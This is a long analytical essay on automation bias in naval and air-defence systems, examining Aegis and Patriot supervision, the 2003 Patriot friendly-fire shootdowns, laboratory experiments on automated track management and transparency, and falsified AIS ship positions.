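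However, an officer can check an aid's reasoning only against the evidence on the display. If the display calculates speed, altitude, course and threat from one track, all four reasons depend on that track. They help an officer catch a bad inference from the track, but if the track has switched to another aircraft, all four will be wrong. For the officer to catch the switch, the display would have to show where each item came from and how the software matched it to the track. The TADMUS and Intelligent Ship reports describe no display with that much detail, and they give no results for crews whose aid gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Laboratory experiments on transparency have since studied that situation with simpler tasks.

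Advocates of naval AI tend to emphasize speed. In *Algorithms of Armageddon*, the retired US Navy captains Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) argued that tragedies had happened because commanders lacked the right information at the right time, and that AI could bring better and faster decisions with fewer people. Their argument only partly fits the Vincennes case, because a read-out in the CIC already showed the aircraft's correct altitude.

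In July 2026, John Babick wrote *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* from the standpoint of a destroyer's executive officer, the second-in-command. He wanted AI that runs on the ship's own hardware, because satellite links fail, an enemy can jam them, and transmitting can give away the ship's position. His examples were mostly unglamorous tasks, such as spotting patterns in maintenance records, condensing logs and finding the right procedure during a fire or flood. When software gives a fault high priority, he wanted the sailors on watch to see which past pattern led to the recommendation and the model's confidence level.

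So Babick wants the software to show its evidence with its answer. This is easier for a gas turbine than for an unknown aircraft, since an engineer can usually check the log. He also wants sailors to trust the software enough to use it, but not so much that they stop thinking, and he worries that a crew used to it could struggle when it fails in combat. The Intelligent Ship designers had a similar worry and suggested that operators might take manual control in peacetime to keep up their skills and learn the automation's limits.

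## Patriot and Aegis: two ways of supervising automated air defence

The laboratory studies did not show how a crew behaves when its software gives a wrong answer without indicating any uncertainty. Crews of Patriot, the US Army's land-based air and missile defence system, faced this in Iraq in 2003 and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have similar automation that can search for an aircraft or missile, track it, label it and fire at it without any human action. The Army and the Navy have supervised that automation differently, so comparing them is one of the few ways to study how much the supervision matters.

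### Who does what

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the functions of Patriot and Aegis. Its account of Aegis comes from a 1991 Navy training manual and a 2003 thesis, so ships today may have other options.

| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identify by hand | Operator weighs position, speed, identification friend or foe (IFF) replies and radio emissions | Same |
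| Identify automatically | IFF doctrine sends queries within a set area; identification doctrine assigns labels | Automatic identification mode assigns labels |
| Remove clutter | Drop-track doctrine | None listed |
| Propose a target | Auto SM doctrine: software flags the threat, operator fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode: software flags and ranks threats, operator fires |
| Fire | Auto-Special doctrine: software fires, operator can halt it | Automatic engagement mode: software fires, operator can halt it |

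Aegis's automatic functions follow doctrine statements, rules that a crew writes in advance. Each sets conditions, such as an area, a speed or a missing IFF reply, and the action the software takes on any track that meets them. A crew can switch the identification rules on separately or together. Drop-track doctrine, the least conspicuous kind, keeps the display readable by removing symbols that look like weather or other clutter. If its conditions are too broad, it will also remove a real aircraft's symbol, and an officer is unlikely to question a track that isn't on the screen.

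Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the ship's main anti-aircraft weapon) needs an operator's approval to fire, and Auto-Special leaves the operator only a veto.

### A rule written at nine in the morning

Suppose a cruiser is operating near a hostile coast and its captain is worried about missiles that fly just above the sea. At 09:00 the ship's officers write two statements:

1. Label as hostile any air track that is within 40 nautical miles, approaching from the direction of the coast, faster than 500 knots, below 3,000 feet and not answering IFF.
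2. Fire at any track with that label that comes within 15 nautical miles.

This is sensible against the missile they have in mind, because the ship's radar would first detect it only about 16 nautical miles away. The missile would then meet the second condition within seconds, before anyone could assess it.

At 02:00 the following morning, a friendly jet with a broken transponder returns from the coast, flying low at 540 knots. It meets every condition, so the software labels it hostile at 40 nautical miles. When the jet reaches 15 nautical miles, 2 minutes 47 seconds later, the software launches a missile unless someone has intervened.

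The watch at 02:00 can still prevent the shot, but the officers made the most important judgement 17 hours earlier, when they let a missing reply count as evidence of an enemy. Unlike a crew firing by hand, the watch now needs a reason to stop the engagement rather than a reason to start it. Raising the rule's minimum speed to 600 knots would have spared the jet, but the system would then ignore a missile flying at 580 knots.

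Officers who write the rule in advance have hours instead of seconds to decide. They can consult pilots and lawyers and test the rule against the previous day's traffic to see which aircraft it would have hit, though they can't know that one transponder will fail that night. If they had used Auto SM for the second statement, the jet would still have been mislabelled, but someone would have had to act on the label.

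### Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, looked back on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on Patriot and other Army air defences. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against long-range nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a high tolerance for mistakes made sense. Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, which is much more cluttered and where objects are far easier to misidentify. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations.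 He also considers the automatic mode mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a soldier can influence an engagement without taking back full control.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. It later upgraded the system to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to direct each step, and in the Gulf War of 1991 crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no shootdown followed, and he thinks the Army came out of the war complacent. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002 an Army manual described automatic engagement as the default.

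### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, based on the aircraft's flight profile and lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them once it began to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

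The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol appeared, apparently coming straight at them. They had about one minute to respond. They queried the track by IFF and got no answer. The missing reply added almost no new information, since it was already among the reasons for the classification, though the crew presumably took it as confirmation. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked it before engine start and found it working.

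The crew had little else to go on:

- Coalition aircraft also used Mode I, an unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. A power failure would presumably have silenced Mode I too, so the codes may not have saved this particular aircraft.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means a battery working alone, not software firing alone.
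- Waiting would have helped. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had covered generic threats more than false alarms.

The American and British investigations emphasised different causes. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and traced the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry accepted that the transponder had failed and that the crew had followed the rules, but listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned how the Army had programmed, connected or used Patriot. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament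 that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful because transponders will fail again, and the other factors determine what happens when they do.

### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries leave the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

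Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala when the Patriot screens showed an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Commanders had added this step as a human check, and the director meant only for the batteries to prepare. He either did not know or forgot that they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which meant the software would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. It fired, and White was killed.

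*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Texas television station, gives more detail. Riggs had been embedded with the battalion for weeks but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed Army sources for it. They told him that the display showed the symbol with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position, and indicated that several batteries were tracking it. A soldier could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the battery fired before anyone had checked.

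About 100 miles further south, officers at another battery saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 in White's flight change from unknown to ballistic missile. They also had orders to launch, but because they were further back, they had more time to look at the flight data, and they held fire.

The accounts disagree about what was on the screen. Riggs's sources say the symbol was White's aircraft. Hawley says it was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, with no object behind it, and that the Patriot missile, which uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight, homed in on the F/A-18 instead. According to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), Central Command's investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, a finding closer to Riggs's account than to Hawley's.

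Whether checking the track's speed would have helped the operators depends on whether the track was the jet or a phantom. The jet's speed would have shown that it wasn't a missile. But a phantom's calculated speed might well have looked like a missile's, and checking it would have made a careful officer more certain of the wrong answer. The second battery's experience suggests that the check could work, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was functioning, so nobody can replay the engagement to find out.

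An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unjustified and an obvious case of hindsight bias, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It certainly or probably hit every one, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Any criticism of the automation should take this record into account.

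Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would show about four false missiles beside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would be wrong. In a war with the same flights and 900 enemy missiles, those four errors would make up less than half a per cent of the symbols. Trusting every symbol would be sensible in the second war but dangerous in the first, even with identical software. The board similarly judged that Patriot's largely automatic protocol was what a heavy missile attack would need, but that it suited this war poorly.

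The true proportion in 2003 was probably worse than a third. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, many of them not caused by any aircraft, and he saw some of them before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, which built Patriot, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

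There had been nine real missiles and hundreds of false tracks, so a missile symbol alone was poor evidence of a real missile. The soldiers knew this and had been trying to learn to tell the two apart. Riggs's sources said that the track on 2 April resembled none of the false ones they had seen. The apparent agreement of several radars seems to have convinced the soldiers. If interference caused the track and affected several radars at once, their agreement was not independent evidence.

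The board also found that the encrypted IFF system, Mode IV, had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. Another shortfall was that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not routinely exchange and correlate tracks, which could leave a battery "very much alone". In a third incident, a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

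### More control for people who struggle to use it

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with new software, displays and training. Hawley, who led the Army Research Laboratory's human-factors study after the shootdowns, supports some of that but is much less confident that people can do the job. He thinks it is in many ways unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The general who asked for the study described the problem as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. People are bad at watching for long periods when nothing happens, and when something does, they have to rebuild their understanding of the situation in seconds.

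US policy required "positive human control" of such systems. In practice, Hawley writes, this could mean little more than having somebody sitting at the console. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to. He blames too little training, the drilling of procedures by rote, and Army postings that moved soldiers on before they became proficient. He recommends long practice with difficult cases, so that crews learn from experience when to trust the software and when to check it.

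Hawley had a stake in this story and tells it partly as a vindication, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode before 1984 and again in a 1992 paper. But he gave those warnings before the events, so he was not relying on hindsight when he made them.

Immediately after the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval for each engagement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for approval, so the rule nearly removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. The Army later added another check on engagement decisions and taught soldiers how to query the software's classifications. As of 2017, it had not lengthened the training much, and similar mistakes still happened in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

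### How much the organisation explains

Kahn and colleagues use this history to argue that organisations can build automation bias into the way they work. Given two similar systems, they say, the Army favoured the machine's decisions and the Navy favoured the human's. For the Army, they cite the manual that made automatic mode the default, the rote training, and the confidence left over from 1991. For the Navy, they cite the warning in the 1991 training manual that IFF equipment might be faulty, and the use of several qualified sailors to help identify a track, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. They also say that certification shapes bias, but offer little evidence of how it differs between the two services.

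There is strong evidence for the Army half of this comparison. The British inquiry, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all describe crews whom the Army had taught to trust the software. The evidence for the Navy half is weaker. The passage from the 1991 manual is sceptical about a piece of equipment, but it also includes the instruction that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Following that instruction would have led a crew to shoot down the Tornado. Vincennes is also a poor example of a bias against automation, because its crew followed mistaken spoken reports and showed no particular distrust of Aegis.

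The two systems also differ in task, design and crew, which complicates the comparison. In 2003 Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, and anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but not aircraft. Its crews had little time to decide, with many friendly aircraft overhead. An Aegis ship faces a wider range of targets, some of which leave minutes for a radio call. If the Army preferred automatic mode, the ballistic missile threat gave it a reason to. Kahn and colleagues themselves say that an Aegis crew can activate identification rules one at a time, while Hawley complains that Patriot offered little between full automation and none. Whatever its training, a Patriot battery with two soldiers at the screens and a relayed radio link has fewer chances to catch an error than a cruiser's combat information centre.

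The paper does not cover time pressure, workload or stress, which is a serious gap because these seem to explain why the Patriot crews acted differently. On the night White died, one battery fired and another held fire, though both belonged to the same Army and had the same kind of equipment. The battery that fired had only seconds to decide, while the other was 100 miles further back. According to Riggs, the battery that had fired saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once the next day, lost contact with its headquarters, and did not shoot, although it had the authority to. Its doctrine and training cannot have changed much overnight, but its crew had stopped believing the display.

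This is consistent with the organisational explanation, because the Army could have given its crews that doubt earlier by circulating the report from Jordan. But it suggests that specific organisational factors, such as whether one unit hears about another's false tracks, explain more than a service's general attitude to machines.

The Navy's approach did not reliably protect its own pilots either. A month after the paper appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation cited a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The incident supports the claim that training matters but weakens the claim that the Navy had the right approach.

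A larger loss followed over Kuwait on the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern time. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data also list the three jets as friendly-fire losses. CENTCOM's statement gave no cause for the mistake, which was still under investigation. As Air Data News noted, the statement did not specify whether the weapons came from the ground or from another aircraft, so the incident can't count as a third Patriot case.

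## Experiments on how people use automated track management

In a laboratory, researchers can make tracking software fail at a chosen moment and record whether the operator notices. The TADMUS researchers reported no such tests, and investigators of the Patriot shootdowns could only reconstruct what the crews had seen. Much of the experimental evidence on naval tracks comes from Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia, which works with scientists from the Australian defence department.

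### The simulated submarine

The group's usual task simplifies a track manager's job in a submarine control room. Participants watch a display of contacts moving around the submarine. They classify each contact from its position and heading over time, mark its closest point of approach, and order a dive when the rules require one.

Suppose a contact is 8 km west and 6 km north of the submarine, moving due east relative to it at 20 km/h. The contact is 10 km away and will pass 6 km to the north in 24 minutes. A participant can't predict that pass from the contact's position at one moment and has to keep following its movement. Classifying the contact also requires this. The tasks therefore rely on much of the same information, so when software takes over one, the participant may stop collecting facts that the others need.

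### Gathering, recommending and acting

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and reported less workload while the software worked, but they understood the situation less well and did worse when the software failed. These drawbacks were most likely once the software went beyond analysing information and began to select actions.

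In *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management* (2017), Stephanie Chen, Troy Visser, Samuel Huf and Loft tested automation that gathered and analysed information but left every decision to the participant. Over three experiments, they compared automation that was always on, automation that participants switched on when they wanted it, and adaptive automation, which came on when the task became busy. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the purpose of adaptive automation as supporting people only when their performance is in jeopardy.

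In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, Tatasciore, Bowden, Visser and Loft (2021) compared three groups of participants. One group received recommendations from software, a second had software that carried out the actions itself, and a third worked by hand. Late in the task, the software recommended or carried out wrong classifications.

The table compares each kind of automation with fully manual work:

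| What the software did | Automated tasks | Workload | Task left to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathered and analysed, always on | Better | Lower | Worse |
| Gathered and analysed, when the participant chose | Moderately better | Lower | Worse |
| Gathered and analysed, when the task was busy | No better | No lower | Worse |
| Recommended actions | Better | Lower | Worse |
| Carried out actions | Perfect until the failure | Lower | No worse |

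All three arrangements in the 2017 experiments reduced situation awareness, even though participants still made every decision. This casts doubt on the idea that automating the analysis is safe as long as a person decides. The adaptive version did worst, since it reduced awareness without improving performance or reducing workload.

More surprisingly, software that acted by itself did no measurable harm to the remaining manual task or to situation awareness (last row of the table). A likely reason is that people who receive recommendations have to read and answer them, while people whose software acts alone can attend to something else. But people using software that acted alone were also less likely to notice when it began to misclassify contacts. Just after the failure, they classified contacts less accurately than people who had worked by hand throughout.

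The researchers separately measured return-to-manual performance, which is how well people worked once they had taken a task back from the software. The 2017 experiments showed no significant loss. In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2020), Tatasciore and colleagues found that participants could resume manual work both when they knew the automation was off and when it gave wrong advice. In the 2021 experiment, people whose software had acted for them did manual work afterwards as well as people who had never had the software, so their difficulty was in noticing that it had failed.

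This is only partly encouraging for ships, because the participants had learned the manual task shortly beforehand, whereas a crew may not have classified contacts by hand for months. Operators who have lost the skill won't regain it just by noticing that the software has failed.

### Showing the reasons for advice

Operators might catch more of the software's mistakes if they can see the reasons for its recommendations. Researchers in this area call displaying those reasons transparency. Loft's group has tested transparency mostly on a different military task, choosing an uninhabited vehicle for a mission, so the results apply to track management only by analogy.

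In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle, along with route conditions such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants always saw how the adviser had weighted the three criteria. In half the missions, they also saw which conditions it had taken into account and the predicted effects of those conditions on each vehicle. With this fuller display, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster, and reported lower workload and more trust.

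Using advice accurately means accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so suspicion only helps people who can tell good advice from bad. A participant who always agreed with this adviser would choose correctly in 75 missions out of 100. One who accepted 90% of the right advice and rejected 40% of the wrong advice would average 67.5 + 10 = 77.5. If that participant became more suspicious and accepted 80% of the right advice but rejected 60% of the wrong advice, the average would fall to 60 + 15 = 75, the same as always agreeing.

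The experiment also tested confidence labels, with a similar result. About half the participants saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When it was only somewhat confident, these participants rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and they took longer. The labels made no difference to overall accuracy, with or without the fuller display. Babick had wanted a destroyer's crew to see both the past pattern behind a recommendation and the model's confidence level. These results support showing the pattern more than the confidence level.

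Other studies of confidence displays have had mixed results. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter studied pilots in icing conditions. Pilots who saw a decision aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, they commonly disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, even though it was sometimes still right.

A drawback of transparency is that it can make people more inclined to agree with advice, possibly because displayed reasons can look like evidence that somebody has already checked the answer. It had this effect in two earlier vehicle experiments by Loft's group, where most of the improvement came from accepting right advice rather than rejecting wrong advice. One, by Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), found that participants doing a second task at the same time trusted the transparent adviser more,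 decided faster and leaned towards agreeing with it. The other, by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), examined transparency under time pressure. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

Gegoff and colleagues (2023), also from Loft's group, told participants before each block of missions how reliable the adviser would be. When reliability was lower, transparency helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. But when reliability was high, transparency didn't reduce their acceptance of wrong advice, possibly because they no longer examined the reasons closely. This is the result that matters most for a warship, because a naval tracker is right most of the time and its operators are therefore in the situation where transparency helped least.

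### Teams and shared consoles

*Go Deeper, Go Deeper*, a study of submarine command teams, points out that earlier track-management experiments tested individuals rather than whole teams. On a real submarine, sonar operators detect contacts and others estimate their range, course and speed, while the track manager checks and prioritises the results.

Michailovs, Pond and colleagues, in *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*, compared two sets of consoles for an undersea command team. With the less integrated consoles, information stayed on the console where it was produced. For example, the sonar console showed how fast a contact's bearing was changing, but the operator who needed that figure to work out the contact's course had to ask for it. The more integrated consoles gave each operator the information they needed, whoever had produced it.

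Sixteen teams of six novices, recruited from the university's community pool, took part in a nine-hour session. The researchers scored each team's picture by its errors in contacts' positions, giving more weight to important contacts. They weighted warships three times as heavily as merchant ships, and contacts within 5,000 yards three times as heavily as those beyond 10,000 yards. An error therefore counted nine times as much for a close warship as for a distant merchant ship, before the scoring accounted for course and behaviour.

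With the integrated consoles, teams built a more accurate picture, maintained better situation awareness and reported less effort. In the British Intelligent Ship trial, by contrast, officers' awareness seemed to fall when the programs exchanged data directly. This may be because people using the Australian consoles still had to work out the answer from the information they received, while the British programs passed much of the work among themselves.

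A second study, with 16 teams of five novices, a heavier task and modified consoles, confirmed the benefit for situation awareness and for one workload measure. It didn't confirm the other findings on self-reported workload or some of those on team performance. The two studies had different designs, so it is hard to say which result to trust. In the first study, Michailovs and colleagues also tested one team of six experts from the naval base HMAS Stirling. This showed that the simulator works with experts, but one team is weak evidence about experts in general.

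### A fuller picture with new errors

In an earlier Australian experiment, naval personnel used a tracking system that made real fusion errors. *Virtual Battle Experiment AS-4* (Huf, Arulampalam and Manning, 2006) describes a simulated submarine patrol in August 2003. The submarine could receive tracks from two friendly frigates and an uninhabited aircraft while it watched for hostile warships among merchant and fishing vessels.

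Three track managers compiled pictures of the same sea. The first used only the submarine's own sensors. The second also used the network's tracks and worked under the commanding officer's direction. The third also had the network's tracks but could combine them without asking anyone.

The two networked pictures were much more complete than the submarine's own picture, with 50 to 70% more detections early in the patrol. At mid-morning, the networked display showed hostile ships approaching from the south-south-east, while the submarine's own display showed only two contacts, neither hostile. The submarine's sonar did not detect one of the two hostile frigates until the run was almost over. By then the other units had been tracking the frigates for several hours.

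Combining tracks did not always make them more accurate. One merchant ship's position error rose to about 3.5 km around the time the submarine's own sonar track was added. The third track manager placed one of the hostile frigates more than 3 km from its true position for over an hour. Across all contacts, 60 to 90% of the estimated positions were within 3 km of the truth, a distance the researchers chose to represent the typical area a torpedo would search. The commanding officer would probably still have preferred the networked picture, since a frigate shown 3 km out of place is more useful than one that isn't shown at all, although the error makes it less useful as a target.

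The display could also draw an area of uncertainty around each contact. The researchers had expected realistic areas to increase the commander's trust, but nobody used them. This probably mattered little, because the share of contacts that were actually inside their areas varied widely during the run.

Every five minutes, the operators rated their workload from 1 to 7. The track manager working with the commanding officer reported a fairly high workload, while the independent one reported a very low workload for a similar job. Huf and colleagues suggest that the extra effort went into discussing the picture with the commander. If so, supervision itself adds to workload, and designers could easily mistake this for a problem with the software.

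The operator who had only the submarine's sensors rated his understanding of the situation as high, although his picture lacked most of the contacts. His rating may have been accurate for the area those sensors covered. It also shows the weakness of self-rated awareness, because people can't allow for ships they don't know about when they rate themselves.

This was a single exploratory run at a slow pace, and Huf and colleagues did not claim that the fuller picture would have won a battle. The run is still valuable because it included fusion errors. In most of the other experiments, any mistakes the software made were in its advice, and the positions on the screen were correct.

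### A friend, an enemy and a second opinion

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested advice on a much larger sample of about 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries. The samples represented all adults in Australia, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, but only urban adults in China and Russia.

Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a guide to features such as wing and tail shapes. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and was described either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training.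 The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

People with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They argue that the least informed people avoid AI, those who know a little rely on it too much, and the best informed come closer to relying on it the right amount.

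The curve is real but shallow, and it measures how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that well-informed people ignored more bad advice, or that they ignored more advice of any kind. Some evidence supports the first reading. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose with their AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. But the sample had few experts at the top of the scale, and only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

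Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. The researchers set correctness at random for every adviser, so an adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right. Still, following such an adviser is sensible for someone who is nearly guessing. People changed their answers most often for a well-tested human, but they preferred the algorithm when testing was unfinished.

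*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up using the same experiment, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all easier trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for AI background, trust, practice score, age and sex.

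Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. They also took part in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, when AI tools were far less familiar. The adjustment should remove some of these differences, but it cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of the kind of person who chooses West Point.

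The follow-up also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure, which would make under-reliance by far the more common mistake, is probably too high. About half the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject about nine in ten correct recommendations to reach 45% of all trials. The number of trials also roughly matches the number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. If those rounds were included, participants who kept a right answer after the algorithm confirmed it would be counted as rejecting its advice.

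Under-reliance is also dangerous, because a crew that ignores a correct missile warning may lose the ship. Kahn and colleagues cite Vincennes as an example, but they wrongly state that the crew rejected Aegis's identification of the aircraft as an airliner. Aegis made no such identification, so the crew neglected its data rather than rejecting its advice.

### When agreement is reasonable

Whether someone relies too much on software depends on how often the software is right, how often the person is right, and how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose software correctly identifies aircraft as friendly or enemy 99% of the time, and an officer using separate evidence does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common, and that the software and the officer make errors independently. The software is right and the officer wrong in 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% of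 cases, and the officer is right and the software wrong in 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9%. When they disagree, the software is therefore right 11 times out of 12.

An officer who always deferred to the software would sometimes follow wrong advice, and researchers who counted only those cases would call this automation bias. Deferring is the better policy for an action that takes little effort and can be reversed, such as turning a radar towards an aircraft, but it may be wrong when the decision is whether to fire. If the software labels the aircraft hostile and the officer thinks it is friendly, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the officer is right. Holding fire is then the better choice if wrongly shooting down a friend is more than 11 times as bad as wrongly sparing an enemy.

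Laboratory participants get wrong advice far more often than a ship's crew would. The vehicle adviser was wrong a quarter of the time, and Horowitz and Kahn's advisers about half the time. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Crews at sea may therefore miss a larger share of the software's errors than these participants did, though the software should make fewer errors.

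People also find it hard to stay alert for rare events. According to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people who search sonar data for threats on the sea floor commonly inspect entire datasets without finding any. Experiments that schedule a failure within a session of a few hours do not reproduce months of watches in which nothing goes wrong.

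The participants' inexperience could bias the results in either direction. An experienced track manager has seen many real contacts and may spot an odd one that a student would miss, but has also seen the software be right thousands of times and may trust it too much. Loft's group has studied some expert track managers, but its main results on automation and transparency come from students, who were in no danger if they ignored a warning. Among the team studies, the console experiments had one expert team, and the naval personnel in the 2003 run did not find their patrol demanding.

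People on ships will most likely also lose track of whatever the software handles for them, because this pattern follows from where people direct their attention and appeared under several designs. The size of the effect will probably differ. The encouraging results on return to manual work need the most caution, because a participant can usually correct a misclassified contact by looking at its movement. If a ship's tracker has joined echoes from two aircraft, the movement on the screen is also wrong, and an operator who takes over by hand starts from the same false track.

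## False warship positions in the maritime picture

A naval headquarters monitors far more sea than its navy's sensors can cover, so much of its picture comes from positions that ships report themselves. These reports can be false before any tracking software processes them. In 2020 and 2021, someone fabricated tracks for at least 15 naval vessels, and possibly nearly 100.

### How a ship's own report gets into the picture

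While a ship is under way, its Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder broadcasts an identity number, position, course and speed every few seconds. The position normally comes from the ship's GPS receiver. Nearby ships, satellites and antennas ashore receive the broadcasts. Companies and volunteers collect the messages and pass them to tracking websites and paid services, which also supply governments. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a multinational body that advises merchant ships in the Middle East, takes some of its traffic figures from the data company S&P and from SeaVision, a US government display.

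A radar echo comes from an object, and the object's crew can't normally choose where it appears. An AIS position is only a report, which is true if the named ship sent it, the ship's GPS receiver was right, and nobody inserted or changed the message on its way to the display. But unlike an echo, it comes with a name.

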